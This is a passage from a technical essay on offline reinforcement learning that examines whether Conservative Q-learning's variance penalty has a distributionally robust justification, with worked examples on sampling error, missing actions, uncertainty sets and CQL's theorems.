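A few observations from the new environment can help more than a larger radius. *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information* (2026) points out that a set centred on the old environment must be large enough to include the new one, which makes the policy too cautious when the two are far apart. Suppose the probability of the good state in the example rises from 0.80 to 0.95. A chi-squared ball around the old value that includes 0.95 also includes 0.65, so the action's worst-case value is 6.5, although it is now worth 9.5. The paper instead centres the set on an estimate of the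 new environment, which allows a smaller radius. The remaining uncertainty comes largely from the small sample, and more data from the new environment can reduce it.

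## Does the variance theorem carry over to Q-learning?

The DRO interpretation of CQL(var) depends on Duchi and Namkoong's theorem, which relates the worst case over a chi-squared ball to a mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The theorem's inequality is algebraic, so it holds for any list of numbers, including Q-values. The theorem also leads to a confidence level for an unknown mean, but this does not carry over to CQL(var) because the standard deviation in its penalty does not measure sampling error.

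### Variance across actions and sampling error

Duchi and Namkoong consider one decision with a loss on each of $n$ independent observations. The losses differ because the observations are random, so their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$ estimates how far the average may lie from the true mean. CQL(var) instead uses the estimated values of different actions in one state, which differ because the actions differ. Kumar and colleagues let the designer choose the action distribution $\hat P$, so nobody sampled actions from it, and the learner can compute the average of $Q$ under it exactly.

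Suppose a state has 100 visits and two actions, each recorded 50 times, and the episode ends after one action. The first action always gives a reward of 10 and the second always gives 0. Neither value is in doubt, but under a uniform $\hat P$ the standard deviation is 5, and the standard-deviation term (with $\rho = 1/2$) is $5/\sqrt{100} = 0.5$. Training with $\alpha = 5$ lowers the first value to 9.5 and raises the second to 0.5, which shrinks a real difference for no statistical reason.

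Now suppose that both estimates are 5, but the first action occurs 99 times and the second once. If the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1, the standard errors are 0.1 and 1. The standard deviation across actions is zero, although the second value is very uncertain. The linear term, the average under $\hat P$ minus the average under $\beta$, is also zero, but its gradient is not. On its own, this term would lower the second action's value by $49\alpha$ and raise the first's by about $0.49\alpha$. Once the values separate, the standard-deviation term pulls them back together, so the second value falls by only $44\alpha$. The term from the variance theorem therefore weakens the penalty on the poorly measured action. It strengthens the penalty only if that action still has the higher value after the update, and its value then falls by $54\alpha$.

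The linear term depends only on an action's share of the data, so with a million visits in the same proportions it would still lower the second action by about $49\alpha$, even though that action would have 10,000 observations. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classes CQL as "uncertainty-free" and gives $\pi/\beta - 1$ as CQL's implicit substitute for an uncertainty estimate. The standard-deviation term in Liu and colleagues' DROMO has the same weakness as the one in CQL(var), because it measures how much $Q$ differs between state-action pairs.

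An explicit estimate measures uncertainty about one action at a time. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes training several Q-functions and taking the variance of their estimates for the same state and action. In the first case the estimates would agree, as they should. In the second case the result depends on how the Q-functions differ, because their estimates will also agree if they all fit the single observation closely. *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) warns that such methods are very sensitive to the quality of the uncertainty estimate, and that a good penalty weight is hard to find.

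*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) connects the two kinds of penalty by starting from a penalty on uncertainty and replacing the uncertainty of every state-action pair with the largest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The result is a penalty on the total variation distance between the learned policy and the recorded behaviour. A tighter uncertainty penalty therefore always exists in principle, but according to the paper, penalties on distance from the data are more practical until somebody finds a way to compute uncertainties for neural networks. CQL's penalty uses a chi-squared divergence instead of total variation, but it does not depend on the counts either.

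The benefit of penalising uncertainty can be measured when the model provides uncertainty estimates. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) compares two policies based on the same posterior. The first chooses the action with the highest mean, and the second chooses the action with the highest mean minus 0.75 posterior standard deviations. At the smallest sample size, the first policy chose a poorly covered action in 49 per cent of test states and the second in 23 per cent. At the largest, the figures were 2.0 and 0.1 per cent, and the second policy's advantage in average quality had shrunk from 0.053 to 0.004. The penalty faded as the data accumulated, whereas CQL's linear term would not have.

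### Independence, a fixed function and convexity

The inequality itself carries over better than Kumar and colleagues suggest. They write that the gap between the worst case and the formula shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size, but with a uniform $\hat P$ over $A$ actions, the gap is exactly zero once the state has at least $2\rho(A-1)$ visits. This is because no number in a set of $A$ can lie more than $\sqrt{A-1}$ standard deviations below the set's mean. For four actions and $\rho = 1/2$, three visits are enough.

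The confidence level would have a meaning for CQL(var) if $\hat P$ were the recorded action frequencies. Those actions are draws from the behaviour policy $\beta$, so the standard deviation of $Q$ divided by $\sqrt{n(s)}$ would be the standard error of the average of $Q$ under $\beta$. This standard error describes the error in estimating $\beta$, not the error in $Q$. Bounding the error in $Q$ requires applying the theorem to the random outcomes that follow an action, as Wang and colleagues do in their chi-squared backup, but the theorem's assumptions then raise separate difficulties.

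Transitions along a trajectory depend on each other, but in a Markov decision process the next states that follow repeated uses of the same action in the same state are independent draws, so independence is a smaller problem than it might seem. However, the number of draws can depend on their outcomes. If a doctor stops prescribing a drug after the first bad reaction, the records always end with a bad reaction, and their average makes the drug look worse than it is. The draws also stop being independent if the recorded state omits something that persists, such as the severity of an illness. Wang and colleagues and Panaganti and colleagues both avoid the problem of outcome-dependent numbers of draws by assuming that the state-action pairs in the dataset are independent draws.

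The theorem also concerns a function chosen before anyone sees the data, whereas Q-learning computes each target from an estimate already fitted to the same data. Duchi and Namkoong's certificate can cover such a function if it holds for every function that training might produce, but the margin must then be much wider. With 16 states and each state's value rounded to one of ten levels, there are $10^{16}$ possible value functions. For 95 per cent confidence, $\rho$ must then be about 375, which puts the worst-case mean 27 standard errors from the sample mean. The correction term falls below a tenth of the range of values only after nearly 14,000 observations of a single state-action pair. The printed version of CQL(var) corresponds to a margin of one standard error. Even if that margin did measure sampling error, it would give about 84 per cent confidence for a single fixed function.

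These figures are for one pair. With 64 pairs and independent errors, 95 per cent bounds would all hold at once less than 4 per cent of the time. For all 64 to hold 95 per cent of the time, each bound needs a confidence level of about 99.92 per cent.

The main computational benefit of Duchi and Namkoong's theorem is that it gives a convex objective, whereas the standard deviation of a convex loss is generally not convex. CQL(var) does not need the theorem for this when $Q$ is a table or a linear function of its parameters, because the standard deviation of the Q-values is then already convex in the parameters, and so is the whole objective if the targets are fixed. With a neural network, $Q$ is a non-convex function of the weights, and replacing the standard-deviation formula with the exact worst case does not restore convexity.

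The last difficulty is that errors compound over steps. A target contains the estimated value of the next state, including any error carried back from later states. The spread of values across actions does not reveal this error, because all the actions in a state can share it. *CoinDICE* (2020) instead constructs confidence intervals for multi-step problems by applying a generalised form of empirical likelihood, the method behind the small radii in Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong's work, to the value of a given policy. The intervals have the correct coverage in large samples, and the paper adds a finite-sample bound. This extends the statistical idea to many steps, but it evaluates a whole policy and does not justify a penalty on the spread of Q-values in each state.

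### Logged decisions with a single step

The theorem applies much more directly when each decision has an immediate outcome and no effect on later ones. Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, study this setting, which covers tasks such as choosing advertisements. Each record consists of a context $x_i$, the action $y_i$ that the old policy took, the probability $p_i$ with which it took that action, and a cost $c_i$. The estimated cost of a new policy $\pi$ is

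$$\hat R(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i, \qquad z_i = c_i\,\min\left(M,\ \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}\right).$$

The ratio gives more weight to actions that the new policy takes more often than the old one. Without the cap $M$, the estimate is unbiased if the old policy has some chance of taking each action that the new one can take, but its variance can be unbounded. The cap limits the variance but adds some bias. If the policy is fixed and the records are independent, the $z_i$ are independent bounded losses, as the theorem requires.

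Suppose that the old policy took action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1, that both always earn a reward of 1 (a cost of $-1$), and that $M$ is above 10. Among 1,000 records, 900 show A and 100 show B. The estimated cost is $-1$ both for a policy that always takes A and for one that always takes B. The standard error is 0.011 for A and 0.095 for B, because only a tenth of the records count towards B's estimate and each has a weight of 10. With $\rho = 2$, the worst-case costs are $-0.98$ for A and $-0.81$ for B, so the learner chooses A, the action with more records, whereas the variance across actions did not distinguish between the two.

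When every reward is 1, the variance of $z_i$ without the cap equals the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ between the new and old action probabilities, which is 9 for the policy that always takes B. The statistical margin is a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations. CQL subtracts $\alpha\chi^2$, which uses the same divergence but omits the square root and $n$.

POEM, which Swaminathan and Joachims introduced in 2015, penalises the standard deviation of the $z_i$. Faury and colleagues show that it solves a DRO problem with a chi-squared ball. They state this as an exact result for a sufficiently small radius, which reflects the usual condition that the adversary's weights stay non-negative. The condition tends to fail for rarely logged actions. Suppose one record in 100 has an importance weight of 100 and a reward of 1, and the other 99 contribute zero. With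 $\rho = 2$, the formula gives a cost of 0.99, but the true worst case is 0 because costs here are never positive.

Their certificate is asymptotic in the number of records and holds for a policy fixed in advance. They write that a guarantee for the learned policy with divergence-based sets requires a true distribution with finitely many outcomes. That is too pessimistic, because Duchi and Namkoong's finite-sample certificate covers the chosen decision even if the divergence ball does not contain the true distribution. With a thousand candidate policies, $M = 10$, rewards between 0 and 1, and 100,000 records, the correction term in Duchi and Namkoong's certificate is about 0.04.

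Faury and colleagues turned four datasets for multi-label classification into logs. A model trained on 5 per cent of the training data sampled predictions, and the only feedback the learners received was the number of wrong labels in each prediction. The table shows the average number of wrong labels on test data over 20 runs. KL-CRM uses a KL ball, and aKL-CRM also adapts the strength of the reweighting during training.

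| Dataset | Old policy | No variance penalty | POEM | KL-CRM | aKL-CRM | Training on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.529 | 1.163 | 1.157 | 1.146 | 1.128 | 0.646 |
| Yeast | 5.542 | 4.658 | 4.535 | 4.604 | 4.553 | 2.817 |
| RCV1 | 1.462 | 0.930 | 0.918 | 0.922 | 0.783 | 0.341 |
| TMC | 3.435 | 2.776 | 2.191 | 2.136 | 2.126 | 1.187 |

The variance penalty reduced errors by 21 per cent on TMC but by less than 3 per cent on the other datasets. The adaptive KL version beat POEM on three of the four datasets. On the two datasets where Faury and colleagues varied the size of the log, the differences disappeared when the log was large, as the theory predicts. They chose the radius by cross-validation, so the results show that the objective is useful but do not test the confidence level.

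Extending the estimator to many steps requires multiplying the ratios. If a policy always takes an action that had probability 0.8 under the old policy, only about one trajectory in 87 follows it for 20 steps, and each of those gets a weight of 87. *Offline Policy Optimization in RL with Variance Regularizaton* replaces the product with a single ratio of visit frequencies and penalises the variance of the weighted rewards. The variance contains a squared expectation, whose gradient would normally require two independent samples. The paper avoids this using a duality that in effect writes the variance as the smallest average squared distance from a single number, which can be trained along with the policy.

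Even in the one-step problem, the variance does not reveal missing data. If a policy chooses only actions that are absent from the log, every $z_i$ is zero, and so are the estimate and its variance. This error is harmless when costs are never positive, because 0 is then the worst possible estimate. But when costs are counts of mistakes, 0 is the best possible estimate, and a learner could achieve it by avoiding every action in the log. Faury and colleagues mention a related problem, propensity overfitting, and a self-normalised estimator designed to counter it.

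### Actions and states missing from the data

Every distribution in a chi-squared ball around the observed frequencies gives zero probability to outcomes that never occurred. If an action was never taken in a state, there are no frequencies to centre the ball on. Every method therefore has to make an assumption about these unseen outcomes and actions.

Kumar and colleagues assume in their theory that the dataset contains every action in every recorded state, which is impossible for a finite dataset when actions are continuous. For state-action pairs that don't appear in the dataset, they replace the sampling-error term with a large constant, at least $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward.

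In practice, the value CQL gives an unrecorded action depends on the network and the length of training. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the Bellman error holds the values of recorded actions in place, so a penalty with a suitable weight mainly lowers high values elsewhere. When CQL($\mathcal{H}$) stores its values in a table, the penalty never stops lowering an unrecorded action's value, but it does so more slowly as the value falls. The data do not determine the resulting gap between recorded and unrecorded actions. For example, with one state, one action of each kind, $\alpha = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.0003, two values that start equal are about 5.7 apart after a million gradient steps and 8.0 apart after ten million.

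Wang and colleagues give an unrecorded action a reward of 0, the lowest in their setting, and a transition back to the same state. Its value in the estimated environment is then $\gamma V(s)$, not zero as they write, because the learner could take the best recorded action at the next step. This slip does not affect their robust method, where the uncertainty set contains every next-state distribution when the count is zero. That makes the action's value $\gamma$ times the lowest value of any state, so it can at most tie with a recorded action, and their algorithm settles ties in favour of recorded actions.

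For an unrecorded pair, Panaganti and colleagues use a set that is centred on the uniform distribution and contains every distribution. The indicator in their printed formula would make the radius zero for such pairs and leave only the uniform distribution, but their proofs use the full set. They assume that the reward function is known, which can change the learner's choice. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$, the lowest value of any state is 2, and an unrecorded action has a true reward of 1.

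| Treatment | Assumed reward | Assumed next state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panaganti and colleagues | 1 (known) | Worst state | 2.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0 | Worst state | 1.8 |
| Ni and colleagues | $-1$ at every step | Artificial absorbing state | $-10$ |

If the best recorded action is worth 2.5, Panaganti and colleagues' learner chooses the unrecorded action and the other two learners do not. That choice is sound if the reward is known. Ni and colleagues use the set in the last row to explain methods that exclude unrecorded actions from the backup.

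States missing from the dataset are a further problem. CQL's training never needs their values, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the finished policy may reach them. *Dealing with the Unknown* points out that the agent may then behave unpredictably, because training has not adjusted its Q-function there. The methods for finitely many states can at least list the unseen states and give them low values, but no such list is available for a robot with a camera.

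### Total variation and Wasserstein sets

A total variation ball can include distributions that give probability to states never observed after an action, so it also corrects for a single lucky observation. With 16 states, 4 actions and $\delta = 0.1$, Wang and colleagues' total variation radius is 1 until an action has 13 observations. If state values range from 0 to 10 and the only observation of an action with a reward of 1 led to the best state, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the chi-squared backup gives 10 and the total variation backup gives 1.

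The disadvantage is that the margin no longer depends on the variance. If the same action leads to the best state 10,000 times out of 10,000, the radius is still 0.036 and the expected next value falls from 10 to 9.64. At the same confidence level, the data rule out a combined probability above 0.00065 for all other next states, so the expected value could fall by at most 0.0065. Wang and colleagues chose the chi-squared ball for their main result because its margin grows with the square root of the radius, while the margin of a total variation ball is proportional to the radius. With the chi-squared ball, a radius proportional to $1/N$ therefore gives a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt N$.

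Panaganti and colleagues tested their total variation set on FrozenLake, a grid world with 16 states and 4 actions where the agent slips on ice and must avoid holes. Half the recorded actions came from the best policy and half were random, which left most state-action pairs with few or no observations. Planning with the estimated transitions alone had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 samples. The robust method found the best policy with about 4,000 samples, using the untuned radius from the theory. It did slightly worse than a variance-based penalty on the reward, which also fits the view that total variation discards useful information about the variance.

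Wasserstein sets help when distances between outcomes are meaningful. If the value of a position changes by at most 2 per metre, an adversary that can move the outcome by 0.1 metres on average lowers the expected value by at most 0.2. In CQL, a Wasserstein ball around the recorded actions could include a steering angle of 10.5 degrees when the data contain only 10 degrees. The adversary could then raise the average $Q$ above its average over the recorded actions by at most the radius times the steepest slope of $Q$, so the penalty would control how sharply $Q$ changes between neighbouring actions rather than its variance. This requires the true values to be similarly smooth, which they are not near the edge of a cliff.

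For an action with no observations, the choice of distance makes no difference. The sets of Wang and colleagues and of Panaganti and colleagues then contain every next-state distribution, so the worst case in each set is a transition to the lowest-valued state.

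## What conservative Q-learning guarantees, and under what conditions

Kumar and colleagues derive CQL's guarantees from the tabular update and an assumption about sampling error, without using the variance theorem. In this update, each round of training subtracts a known amount from the target. The assumption is that, with high probability, a backup computed from the dataset differs from the true backup by at most $c/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ counts the observations of the state-action pair and $c$ depends on how noisy the rewards and transitions are. If the subtracted amount exceeds this error, the estimate stays below the true value.

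### Two lower bounds

Theorem 3.1 covers the objective without the raising term. Each round then subtracts $\alpha\mu/\beta$, and the learned values satisfy

$$\hat Q(s,a) \le Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s_t,a_t)}} - \alpha\,\frac{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}\right)\right],$$

where the sum starts from $s$ and $a$ and follows $\pi$. If $\alpha$ is large enough to make every term negative, every action in every recorded state has an estimate below its true value. This requires $\mu$ to give some weight to every action, because an action with $\mu = 0$ has no deduction to offset its error.

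Theorem 3.2 adds the raising term and sets $\mu = \pi$, so the deduction from the policy's average value in a state is $\alpha\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \beta)$, without the factor of one half. For large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value, $\hat V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\hat Q(s,a)$, lies below its true value in every recorded state. The theorem does not bound the values of single actions, and the update raises the values of common ones.

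The raising term has to use the behaviour policy. Kumar and colleagues show that if any other distribution $\nu$ replaces the behaviour policy in this term, the penalty raises the value of some policy. For example, with $\beta = (0.8, 0.2)$ and a uniform $\nu$, the value of the policy $(0.65, 0.35)$ rises by $0.14\alpha$.

The main text of the paper understates the sampling error in Theorem 3.2 because it uses the number of visits to the state rather than the number of observations of each action. If a state has 100 visits and the policy always takes an action with $\beta = 0.2$, only 20 observations are relevant, and the error is 2.2 times as large as the printed term. The appendix uses the count for each state-action pair when it derives the threshold on $\alpha$.

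### Choosing the penalty weight

Theorem 3.2 requires $\alpha$ to exceed the ratio of sampling error to divergence in every state. The table shows how large $\alpha$ must be for policies that always take one action, when $c = 10$ and a state has 100 visits.

| Probability of the action under $\beta$ | Sampling error | Divergence | $\alpha$ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 99.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
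| 0.2 | 2.24 | 4 | 0.56 |

The closer $\pi$ is to the data policy $\beta$, the larger $\alpha$ must be, and no finite value is enough when $\pi = \beta$. The penalty is then zero, so the estimate is an ordinary average that is too high about as often as it is too low. A learned policy therefore violates the condition if it matches $\beta$ in even one state.

A weaker statement avoids this problem. For policies that always take one action, any $\alpha$ of at least $c/(2\sqrt{n(s)})$ (0.5 in this example) limits the excess in each backup to $c/\sqrt{n(s)}$ (here 1), which is the error one would accept for an action with 100 observations.

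The user doesn't know $c$, which has to cover errors in the whole next-state distribution because training fits the value function to the same data. In a problem with 16 states, 4 actions, rewards between $-1$ and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, and 100 observations of every state-action pair, a standard inequality at 95 per cent confidence allows an error of about 60 in a single backup. A policy with a divergence of 0.25 would then need an $\alpha$ of about 240, whereas the fixed value that Kumar and colleagues tried on the robot tasks was 5.

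"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" tuned the penalty weight $\alpha$ instead of estimating $c$. On Atari games it used $\alpha = 4$ with 1 per cent of the recorded data, 1 with 10 per cent, and 0.5 with the first 20 per cent. This roughly matches the theory, in which the required $\alpha$ falls like $1/\sqrt n$, so ten times as much data reduces it by a factor of 3.2.

For most robot tasks, *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* adjusts the penalty weight $\alpha$ during training instead of fixing it. The weight rises while the difference between the log-sum-exp of the Q-values and the average Q-value of the recorded actions exceeds a budget $\tau$, and falls towards zero otherwise. The paper sets $\tau$ to 10 for locomotion and to 5 for the kitchen tasks and the robotic hand. Adjusting $\alpha$ worked better than fixing it on locomotion and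 far better in the ant mazes.

The budget $\tau$ does not depend on sampling error. With two actions, a behaviour policy $\beta = (0.8, 0.2)$ and $\tau = 10$, the penalty switches off unless the rare action's estimated value exceeds the common one's by at least 12.5. If $\tau$ is below the entropy of $\beta$, which is 0.50 here, no Q-function can meet the budget and the penalty weight $\alpha$ grows without limit.

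Kumar and colleagues also describe a variant whose deduction, $\alpha(\mu-\beta)/n(s,a)$, shrinks to zero as data accumulates. With a fixed $\alpha$, the deduction shrinks faster than the sampling error, which falls only like $1/\sqrt n$, so they let $\alpha$ grow with the counts to keep the lower bound.

### A changing policy and a wider gap

Theorem 3.2 evaluates one fixed policy, but CQL changes its policy as it trains. Theorem 3.3 extends the lower bound to this case, ignoring sampling error. Let $\pi_Q \propto e^{\hat Q}$ be the exponential policy for the current estimates, and let the actual next policy lie within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of it. The next policy's value stays below the truth if

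$$\chi^2(\pi_Q \,\|\, \beta) \ \ge\ \varepsilon\,\max_a \frac{\pi_Q(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}.$$

The left side is the deduction for $\pi_Q$, and the right side bounds how much of that deduction the actual policy can avoid. Both sides are proportional to $\alpha$, so it cancels. With $\beta = (0.8, 0.2)$, the permitted distance is 0.56 if $\pi_Q = (0.2, 0.8)$ but only 0.002 if $\pi_Q = (0.78, 0.22)$.

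The condition limits how far the policy is from $\pi_Q$. Kumar and colleagues interpret it as a requirement that the policy change slowly, and they set the policy's learning rate to 0.00003, a tenth of the usual value. But if the Q-function changes quickly, a slow policy gets further from $\pi_Q$. The proof also computes the penalty from the previous estimates, whereas the adversary in CQL($\mathcal{H}$) depends on the new ones, so the theorem applies only approximately to the implemented method.

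Theorem 3.4 compares the average learned value under $\beta$ with the average under $\mu$. Each update adds $\alpha\,\chi^2(\mu \,\|\, \beta)$ to the gap, defined as the average under $\beta$ minus the average under $\mu$. For large enough $\alpha$, the gap exceeds the one that exact backups would give, so estimation errors are less likely to make an unfamiliar action look better than a recorded one. The printed proof reverses the signs of the $\chi^2$ term and of the numerator in the threshold for $\alpha$, but the conclusion holds once they are corrected. The larger gap also makes it harder to identify unfamiliar actions that really are better. If $\mu$ is truly better than $\beta$ by 1 and the update adds 2 to the gap, the learner will rank $\beta$ above $\mu$.

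To check the theorem with neural networks, Kumar and colleagues compared the highest value among randomly drawn actions with the value of the recorded action. The highest random-action value was generally lower than the recorded action's value under CQL but higher under BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions without penalising values. On expert data, the gap under BEAR grew during training and the policy eventually deteriorated.

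### Improvement over the behaviour policy

Theorem 3.6 concerns the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises CQL's objective, the return in the empirical environment minus the chi-squared penalty. It states that, with high probability,

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\beta) - 2K\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{\frac{A\,(\chi^2+1)}{n(s)}}\right] + \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\chi^2\right],$$

where $\chi^2$ is the divergence of $\hat\pi$ from $\beta$ in state $s$, $A$ is the number of actions, and the expectations run over the states that $\hat\pi$ visits in the empirical environment. The constant $K$ contains the sampling constants and grows like $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

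The proof has three steps. First, the return of $\hat\pi$ in the empirical environment exceeds that of $\beta$ by at least the penalty on $\hat\pi$, because $\beta$ has zero penalty and the learner could have chosen it. Second, the true return of $\hat\pi$ may be lower than its empirical return by up to its sampling error. Third, the true return of $\beta$ may be higher than its empirical return by up to its own sampling error.

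Kumar and colleagues bound the error for $\beta$ by the error for $\hat\pi$, which gives the factor of 2. This step isn't valid in general, because the two policies visit different states and $\hat\pi$ may stay in states the data covers well. Keeping the two errors separate fixes the problem. The error for $\beta$ is at most about $K\sqrt{SA/N}$ for $S$ states and $N$ transitions, because the data came from $\beta$ and so contains the states it visits in the right proportions.

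Unlike the lower bound, this result still holds when $\hat\pi$ is close to $\beta$. Once $\alpha$ is at least $(1-\gamma)K\sqrt{A/n(s)}$ in every state, the shortfall is at most $2K\,\mathbb{E}[\sqrt{A/n(s)}]$, however far $\hat\pi$ moves from the data. But the constants are so large that in the problem with 16 states and 4 actions, with known rewards, every state needs about 1.4 million visits before this bound is smaller than the full range of possible returns.

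### Linear functions and neural networks

Theorem D.1 in the appendix replaces the tabular Q-function used so far with a linear function of given features. The claimed result is a lower bound on the policy's value, averaged over the states in the dataset. $\alpha$ must now be large enough to offset the errors that arise because the features cannot represent every target. The proof also includes the claim that the penalty never raises the policy's value, but this is false for some features.

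Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the model can only represent Q-values of the form $2w$ and $w$. With $\beta = (0.8, 0.2)$ and $\pi = (0.2, 0.8)$, the average value is $1.8w$ under $\beta$ and $1.2w$ under $\pi$. The penalty is $\alpha(1.2w - 1.8w) = -0.6\alpha w$, so training increases $w$, and the value of $\pi$ rises by $0.21\alpha$ instead of falling. In the linear case, adding a constant feature removes the problem because the model can then lower all values together.

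The gap between the two policies' values is more reliable. In the example, the value of $\beta$ rises by $0.32\alpha$, more than the value of $\pi$ does. With linear features, the penalty can never narrow the gap between the average values of $\beta$ and $\pi$ over the dataset.

For neural networks, Theorem D.2 assumes that each round is one small gradient step and that the network's output responds linearly to changes in its weights, which is accurate for extremely wide networks. The theorem also requires a matrix to be invertible, which is impossible if the network has more weights than the data distribution has state-action pairs. Under these assumptions the gap still widens, but even a constant feature no longer ensures that the policy's value falls. Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of CQL with deep networks to future work.

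Over many rounds of fitting, the estimates may not converge. Jiang and Xie cite a result from 1996 in which repeated fitting diverges even with infinite data, exact optimisation and a linear function class that contains the true values. A version of it has two states, each with one action and no reward. Both lead to the second state, and the model gives them the values $w$ and $2w$. If the dataset contains both transitions equally often, each round multiplies $w$ by $1.2\gamma$, or about 1.19 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The true values are 0, but a positive initial estimate grows without limit. CQL's estimates also diverge here, because its penalty is zero when a state has only one action.

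This happens because a backup of the values $(w, 2w)$ gives $(2\gamma w, 2\gamma w)$, which the model can't represent. *Bellman completeness* rules this out by requiring the class to contain the backup of every function in it. Enlarging a class can break this condition. Here the class containing only the zero function is complete, but the larger class of all functions $(w, 2w)$ is not.

### Four separate claims

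Discussions of conservative methods often conflate four claims: that the estimated value is below the true value, that the learned policy is no worse than the behaviour policy, that it is close to the best policy the data covers, and that it still performs well when the environment changes. The first claim alone implies nothing about the policy, and none of the first three implies that the policy will perform well in a changed environment.

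A robust MDP has the first three guarantees if its uncertainty set contains the true environment. A policy's worst-case return over the set never exceeds its true return. By the argument for lower confidence bounds, the learned policy's true return falls short of any other policy's by at most the gap between that other policy's true and worst-case returns. The other policy can be the behaviour policy or the best covered policy.

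| Claim | CQL | True environment in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate below the truth | For the policy's average value, in a table, if $\alpha$ exceeds its threshold | Yes, for every policy |
| No worse than the behaviour policy | Up to sampling error | Up to the amount by which the set underrates that policy |
| Near the best covered policy | Not with a fixed $\alpha$ | Up to the amount by which the set underrates that policy |
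| Withstands a changed environment | No | Only if the set also contains the new environment |

The third claim fails for CQL with a fixed $\alpha$ because its bias remains even with unlimited data. In the earlier one-state example with rewards of 1 and 3 and $\alpha = 4$, the policy that maximises CQL's objective takes the better action 24 per cent of the time, so its expected reward is 1.48 instead of 3. Letting $\alpha$ shrink as the dataset grows removes this bias, but, as in the insulin example, a penalty on action probabilities can still understate how much the policy's visits differ from the data.

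### A lower bound can be true and useless

When rewards lie between $-1$ and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an estimate of $-100$ for every policy is a valid lower bound, but it doesn't help to choose between policies. CQL's estimates can fall below any possible return. With $\alpha = 5$, for example, CQL subtracts 20 per step, or 2,000 in total, from the estimated value of a policy that always takes an action with $\beta = 0.2$.

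Bounds that differ between policies can also lead to the wrong choice of policy. If two policies are worth 5 and 3 and their estimates are 1 and 2, both estimates are valid lower bounds, but the learner picks the worse policy. To be useful, a bound must be close to the true value for at least one good policy. Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 limit the estimates only from above, so they do not guarantee this.

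Kumar and colleagues measured the difference between predicted and actual discounted returns on three datasets for the simulated one-legged robot. A negative number means the prediction was too low.

| Data | CQL($\mathcal{H}$) | CQL without the raising term | BEAR | Minimum of 20 Q-functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre policy | −7.5 | −156.7 | 4.3 | 885,000 |
| Mixture of policies | −10.9 | −22.9 | 1,399 | 2,470 |
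| Mediocre and expert | −43.2 | −151.4 | 65.9 | 24,050 |

Both CQL versions underestimated the true values, at least on average over the recorded states, and the alternatives did not. But the size of the underestimate did not predict the quality of the policy. In the ablation described earlier, removing the raising term lowered the return by 45 per cent on each of the first two datasets, although the underestimate grew by 149 on one and by only 12 on the other. On the third dataset, the underestimate grew by 108 and the return hardly changed.

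### The lowest value function consistent with the data

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove the third claim for general function classes. They take a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate Q-functions and, for each policy, keep those that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation on the data. The policy's score is the lowest value that any of the remaining functions gives it in the initial state $s_0$:

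$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{\pi}} f(s_0,\pi), \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\pi} = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{\mathcal{E}}(f,\pi) \le \epsilon\}.$$

Here $f(s,\pi)$ is the average of $f(s,a)$ over the policy's actions, and $\hat{\mathcal{E}}$ estimates the mean squared Bellman error.

The obvious estimate, the average of $(f(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s',\pi))^2$, includes noise. If the reward is 0, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the next state is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, the correct value is 4.5, but its average squared error is 20.25. A function with less varied next-state values would look better even if it were wrong. Xie and colleagues therefore subtract the smallest error that any function in $\mathcal{F}$ achieves on the same targets. This works if $\mathcal{F}$ is Bellman complete.

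The method needs no margin for each state and action. If $\mathcal{F}_\pi$ contains the true Q-function of every policy, each score is a lower bound and the argument for lower confidence bounds applies again. With $n$ independent transitions, the loss against any policy $\pi^\circ$ is at most of order

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and $\Pi$ is the class of policies. The coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, over functions in $\mathcal{F}$, of the mean squared Bellman error under the visits of $\pi^\circ$ to that under the data. It is at most the coverage coefficient $C_{\pi^\circ}$ and can be much smaller, because a function class may extend what it learned in recorded states to similar ones. For the behaviour policy $C = 1$, so the same theorem also gives the second claim up to sampling error.

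A step in their proof for the practical algorithm also identifies what the adversary controls. Any function $f$ is the exact Q-function of $\pi$ in an environment with the true transitions and a changed reward, and the change in reward equals the Bellman error of $f$. Choosing the lowest consistent $f$ thus means choosing the worst reward function whose mean squared change on the data is small. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains all functions and the Bellman error is known exactly, the worst case lowers the return by

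$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\epsilon\left(1 + \chi^2(d^{\pi} \,\|\, d^{D})\right)}.$$

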